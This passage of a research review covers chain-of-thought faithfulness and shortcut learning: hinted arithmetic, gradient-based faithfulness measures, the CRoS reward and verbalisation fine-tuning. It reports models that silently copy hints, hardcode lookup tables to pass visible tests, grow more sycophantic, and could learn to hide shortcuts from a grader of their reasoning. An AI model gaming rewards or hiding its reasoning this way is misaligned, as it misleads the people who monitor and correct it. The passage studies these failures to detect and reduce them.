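| Selects first | 87.8% → 82.6% | 65.4% → 63.6% | 77.1% → 56.5% |
| Selects first, human rationales | 90.2% → 81.4% | 68.7% → 63.7% | 86.5% → 56.5% |

The models that select first lost less accuracy on FEVER and MultiRC. Human rationales made their losses 3 to 9 points larger, which Chen and colleagues present as harm to robustness. However, after the misleading sentence was inserted, these models scored nearly the same with and without human rationales. Their losses were larger because the rationales had improved their scores on ordinary text.

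The selections on FEVER help to explain this. With human rationales, the first network selected the right sentence in 88% of cases, up from 66%, but it also selected the misleading one in 88%, up from 56%. It had learned to select sentences that looked like evidence, including the misleading one. Adding examples of what to ignore helped more than the rationales did. Chen and colleagues inserted random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalised the network for selecting them. The network then selected the misleading sentence in only 30% of cases, and accuracy with that sentence present rose from 81.4% to 86.1%.

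Selection can also fail completely, as it did on hotel reviews where the task was to judge cleanliness. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 59.3% when an irrelevant sentence was inserted, a larger drop than for the model that read the full text. When the inserted sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", the network selected that adjective 98.5% of the time. These tests measure distraction by irrelevant text. They are only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because they don't reverse a correlation that held in training.

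### Explanations that settle an ambiguous task

Explanations should be most useful where the training data can't distinguish the intended feature from the spurious one. Suppose an agent earns a reward for choosing an object that is always both red and striped. The rewards fit either rule, but the sentence "correct, because it is red" identifies colour as the intended feature. Lin and colleagues proved that this kind of outside information is necessary.

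In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Lampinen and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on tasks with several confounded features and found that explanations could teach the agents which feature mattered. The best kind of explanation depended on the task. In three-dimensional environments, explanations of objects' properties worked better than explanations of rewards, and both worked better than none. When the agents had to learn to run experiments, they learned nothing on the hard levels without explanations of rewards, and adding explanations of properties helped further. A person or program still has to know the intended feature to write the explanations.

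### What a reward for the final answer leaves open

Current reasoning models usually write a chain of thought before they answer, so the text can affect the answer. Developers often train them using reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. A model therefore earns the same reward whether it calculates the right answer or copies it from a hint.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) built an arithmetic task around this problem. Each question includes the hint "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number. The number is correct 75% of the time, so copying it earns an average reward of 0.75. A model that could solve only 60% of the problems itself would earn more by copying than by calculating. It would earn 0.90 by calculating where it could and copying otherwise, if the hints were equally reliable on the problems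 it couldn't solve.

A model can learn to rely on a hint that does not look like one. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in which each question's index number matched its answer. The reward rose during training, but the model failed when the number was missing or misleading.

### Measuring whether the answer depends on the reasoning

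Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by altering the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. They cut it short, insert a mistake, or replace all of it with an ellipsis. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text.

Jia and colleagues instead compare two routes from the prompt P to the answer A: one through the chain of thought C, and a direct one that bypasses it. They look for three properties:

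- *Sufficiency*: the chain of thought determines the answer. A second model reads only C, and its uncertainty about the answer, H(A | C), should be low.
- *Completeness*: once we know C, the prompt tells us nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero. An unmentioned hint that changes the answer violates this.
- *Necessity*: changing C changes the answer.

To estimate the last two, they calculate how strongly the loss on the answer responds to a small change in each token's representation. With g_t for the size of that gradient at token t, the two measures are

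$$\text{direct effect}=\frac{\sum_{t\in P}g_t}{\sum_{t}g_t},\qquad \text{necessity}=\frac{\sum_{t\in C}g_t}{\sum_{t}g_t}.$$

If the gradients add up to 6 over the prompt, 3 over the chain of thought and 1 over the answer, the direct effect is 0.6 and the necessity is 0.3. Both measures are local and have the same weakness as input gradients in images.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four AI judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Consistent with these rates, the entropy and gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. A necessity measure, which blocks attention to the chain of thought and compares the answer distributions, gave the reverse order. But with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an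 even chance of ranking them correctly.

When a model settles on its answer can also help identify shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues track how firmly a model has settled on an answer after each reasoning step. They classify a response to a hinted question as a shortcut if the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. In shortcut responses, the model tends to settle early but still write out the remaining steps. On mathematics with the numbered questions, this signal identified shortcuts with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o reading the text. With an openly stated hint, the scores were 0.73 and 0.64. Early confidence could also mean that a question is easy, and the team kept only challenging mathematics problems.

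### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues also tried to make models route information through the chain of thought. They used a variant of GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. Their methods leave the answers and rewards alone and change only how the model learns from them:

1. *Update mask.* While computing the update, block attention from the answer to the prompt. The model must then account for its answer using the chain of thought, although it could see the prompt when it wrote the answer.
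2. *Gradient mask.* Leave the calculation as it is, but stop the learning signal from passing through those same attention links.
3. *CoT gradient.* Let only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight updates.
4. *FACT.* Shift the internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the loss, then train the model on the shifted version.

The third method replaces each linear layer of the network with

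$$Y=(X\odot m)\,W+\big(X\odot(1-m)\big)\,\mathrm{sg}(W)+b,$$

where m is 1 for positions in the chain of thought and 0 elsewhere, and sg means that no gradient passes through. The output Y is the same as before. The loss on the answer can still change W, but only by way of how the network processes the reasoning.

On the hinted arithmetic, a 1-billion-parameter model with ordinary training followed wrong hints more and more often, while its chain of thought rarely contained the hint. Most methods levelled off near 75% overall accuracy, about what copying the hints would produce. On questions with wrong hints, CoT gradient was substantially more accurate than ordinary training and the other three methods, so it was the only method that clearly reduced reliance on the shortcut.

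All four methods made the hinted number appear more often in the chain of thought. This is weak evidence that the model is open about using the hint, because three quarters of the hints are correct and a model that does the arithmetic will write the same number in those cases. Jia and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, in which they changed the hint in either the prompt or the chain of thought and compared how far the answer distribution moved. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With the two masks and CoT gradient, the two effects stayed about equal or the chain of thought had more effect than the prompt. FACT improved on ordinary training less consistently.

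The other two tasks gave a different result. In one, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They could cheat by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs, though the paper's example prompt forbids this. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without hints, and the team added wrong hints only after training.

| Task | Did CoT gradient reduce use of the shortcut? | Did it make the shortcut more visible? |
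|---|---|---|
| Hinted arithmetic | Partly | Yes |
| Program repair | No | Yes |
| Mathematics, wrong hints added later | No | Yes |

On program repair, models trained with each method soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Ordinary training and the gradient mask almost never produced a chain of thought that revealed the lookup table, while the other three methods often did, mostly by including the table's code. In one example from CoT gradient, the model wrote that the program doesn't handle empty input, offered "a corrected version", and then listed the expected outputs. A reviewer could spot the lookup table, but the model didn't describe it honestly.

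The two masks also need memory that grows with the square of the text's length, which made them infeasible for the 7-billion-parameter model. CoT gradient did not have this problem, and its accuracy on mathematics without hints matched that of ordinary training.

### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, add the dependence to the reward. Earlier rewards of this kind cut the chain of thought short or inserted errors, which changes how much correct information it contains as well as how the steps connect. CRoS shuffles the steps instead:

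1. Treat each line of the chain of thought s as a step, and draw two random orders that differ enough from the original.
2. Use a frozen copy of the starting model to compute ℓ, the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer, with the original text and with each shuffled version.
3. Calculate the score F, where M is the number of shuffled versions:

$$F=\ell(s)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde s_j).$$

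4. Rank the correct responses to each question by F, and give them evenly spaced bonuses from −λ to λ. Wrong answers get no bonus.

If three correct responses have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, their bonuses are λ, 0 and −λ. A response that copies a hint and adds loosely connected remarks should score low, because shuffling the remarks makes little difference.

Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on logic puzzles and number games. The table shows its accuracy on five kinds of problem it hadn't trained on, how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had induced the answer, and a sycophancy score (lower is better). From the third row on, each method adds a bonus to the ordinary reward. CIR also removes parts of the reasoning, and SR rewards chains of thought that contain enough information to derive the answer.

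| Reward | Accuracy, unfamiliar problems | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Correct answer only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| + cutting the text short | 34.2% | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| + CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| + inserting mistakes | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| + SR | 43.8% | 13.3% | 0.106 |
| + CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

Rewarding only the answer slightly reduced how often the model acknowledged hints. CRoS raised this rate well above its starting level and gave the highest accuracy on unfamiliar problems. On new puzzles of the kinds used in training, CRoS only matched the answer-only reward, at 34.5% accuracy.

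The frozen copy makes the score harder to interpret because it measures how much the starting model relies on the order of the steps, which may differ from how much the trained model does. Jia and colleagues raise this objection to a version of their own necessity measure that uses a second model. Sensitivity to order is also an imperfect sign that a model depends on the steps. If a problem requires three separate sums, a model could need all three and still give the same answer when they are reordered.

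### Admitting a shortcut and not using it

CRoS has the highest acknowledgement rate in the table and the worst sycophancy score. These results are compatible because a model can acknowledge a shortcut more often while using it more often.

*Verbalisation fine-tuning*, which Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model to state in its chain of thought when it has exploited a cue or a flaw in the reward. The objective covers only this admission, so a model could meet it perfectly and still take the shortcut every time. The admission can help someone who reads the reasoning to reject the answer, but it doesn't correct the answer.

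Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, combine the two quantities in a simple formula:

$$\text{silent use}=\text{rate of following the cue}\times(1-\text{rate of admitting it when followed}).$$

Suppose one model follows 80% of wrong hints and mentions the hint in 90% of those cases, while another follows 10% and never mentions them. The first model follows a wrong hint without mentioning it 8% of the time, and the second does so 10% of the time. The second is slightly harder to monitor but gives far fewer wrong answers.

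If the sycophancy score is roughly the share of answers that switch to the hint, the formula gives silent use of about 8% for the starting model, 11% with the ordinary reward and 14% with CRoS. These are only estimates, because both inputs are averages over four kinds of hint. They still suggest that CRoS may not have reduced how often the model followed hints without mentioning them, even though it raised the acknowledgement rate. Yu and colleagues think that more sycophancy may be an inherent consequence of relying on the reasoning, since the model carries whatever it writes there into its answer. CRoS also made the model less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

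How often models acknowledge a cue also depends on where it appears. Gema and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with a cue to the user's preference. The cue was either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool such as email search. Every model was more likely to state its decision to adapt the answer when the cue was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models also stated this decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw documents than when a summary stated it. A model that learns to acknowledge cues in its prompt may therefore not acknowledge a similar cue in a retrieved document.

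### When the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the usual view that omitting an influence makes a chain of thought unfaithful. They call the omission incompleteness, because a chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few sentences and may leave out an influence while still being accurate about what it includes.

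To test the idea, they measured how much of a hint's effect passes through a chain of thought that never mentions it. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x and x_h the question without and with the hint, and c and c_h the chains of thought that the model writes for each. On average over questions, the two effects are

$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

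Suppose p is 0.10 for the original question and reasoning. If adding the hint to the question raises p to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If instead putting the hinted reasoning after the original question raises p to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25, and the hint affects p through reasoning that doesn't mention it. For hints attributed to a professor, the indirect effect was positive for all three smaller models on all three datasets.

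A second experiment sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For hints in hidden metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples hardly raised this chance. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting. But 16 samples would also reach 90% if each had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and the curve would be flat if that chance were near zero. The curves therefore don't settle whether reporting was incomplete. The AI judge that decided whether a text mentioned the hint was also poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. However, a comparison with other faithfulness tests gave the same result when the team kept only texts without any of the hint's words.

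The indirect effect is the stronger evidence, and it supports the narrow claim that reasoning can be relevant to the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint. It also shows a limit of rewarding models for answers that depend on their reasoning. A hint can lead the model to write a one-sided argument for the hinted answer, and the answer can then depend entirely on that argument. Such a response could score well on necessity or CRoS even though it came from a shortcut. Detecting the shortcut requires changing or removing the hint and checking whether the answer changes.

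### Grading the reasoning text

A grader could read each chain of thought and reward models that honestly admit using shortcuts, but training would then favour text that the grader accepts, whether or not it is honest. A model could learn to stop mentioning a lookup table while still using it, just as a policy learns to exploit the biases of a reward model. Researchers at OpenAI warned in 2025 that optimising against a monitor could promote this kind of concealment, and in September 2026 the company's practice was to withhold chains of thought from its graders.

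Zaman and Srivastava have a related worry that the tests of verbalisation fine-tuning closely resemble its training data, so it's unclear whether the model has learned to disclose what actually influences its answers or only to mention a familiar type of hint.

One reply is that a method can encourage dependence without judging what the text says. Jia and colleagues' method does this most fully, because its reward does not score the chain of thought at all. CRoS rewards a property of the text, but it gives no reward for admissions or a reassuring tone in themselves.

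Models can also exploit this kind of reward, as they did with the earlier versions. When the reward was based on cutting the text short, chains of thought averaged 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the ordinary reward, and only 27% explicitly derived the final answer. When a chain contains little useful information, the answer is closer to a guess, so almost any cut can change it. When the reward was based on inserting mistakes, the share of responses that showed self-correction fell from 18% to 12%, since a model that checks its work would notice the inserted error. CRoS mostly avoided these problems. Its chains averaged 1,762 tokens, and 74% explicitly derived the answer. Its main tests used a 4-billion-parameter model on short puzzles, and Yu and colleagues leave tests on reward hacking to future work.
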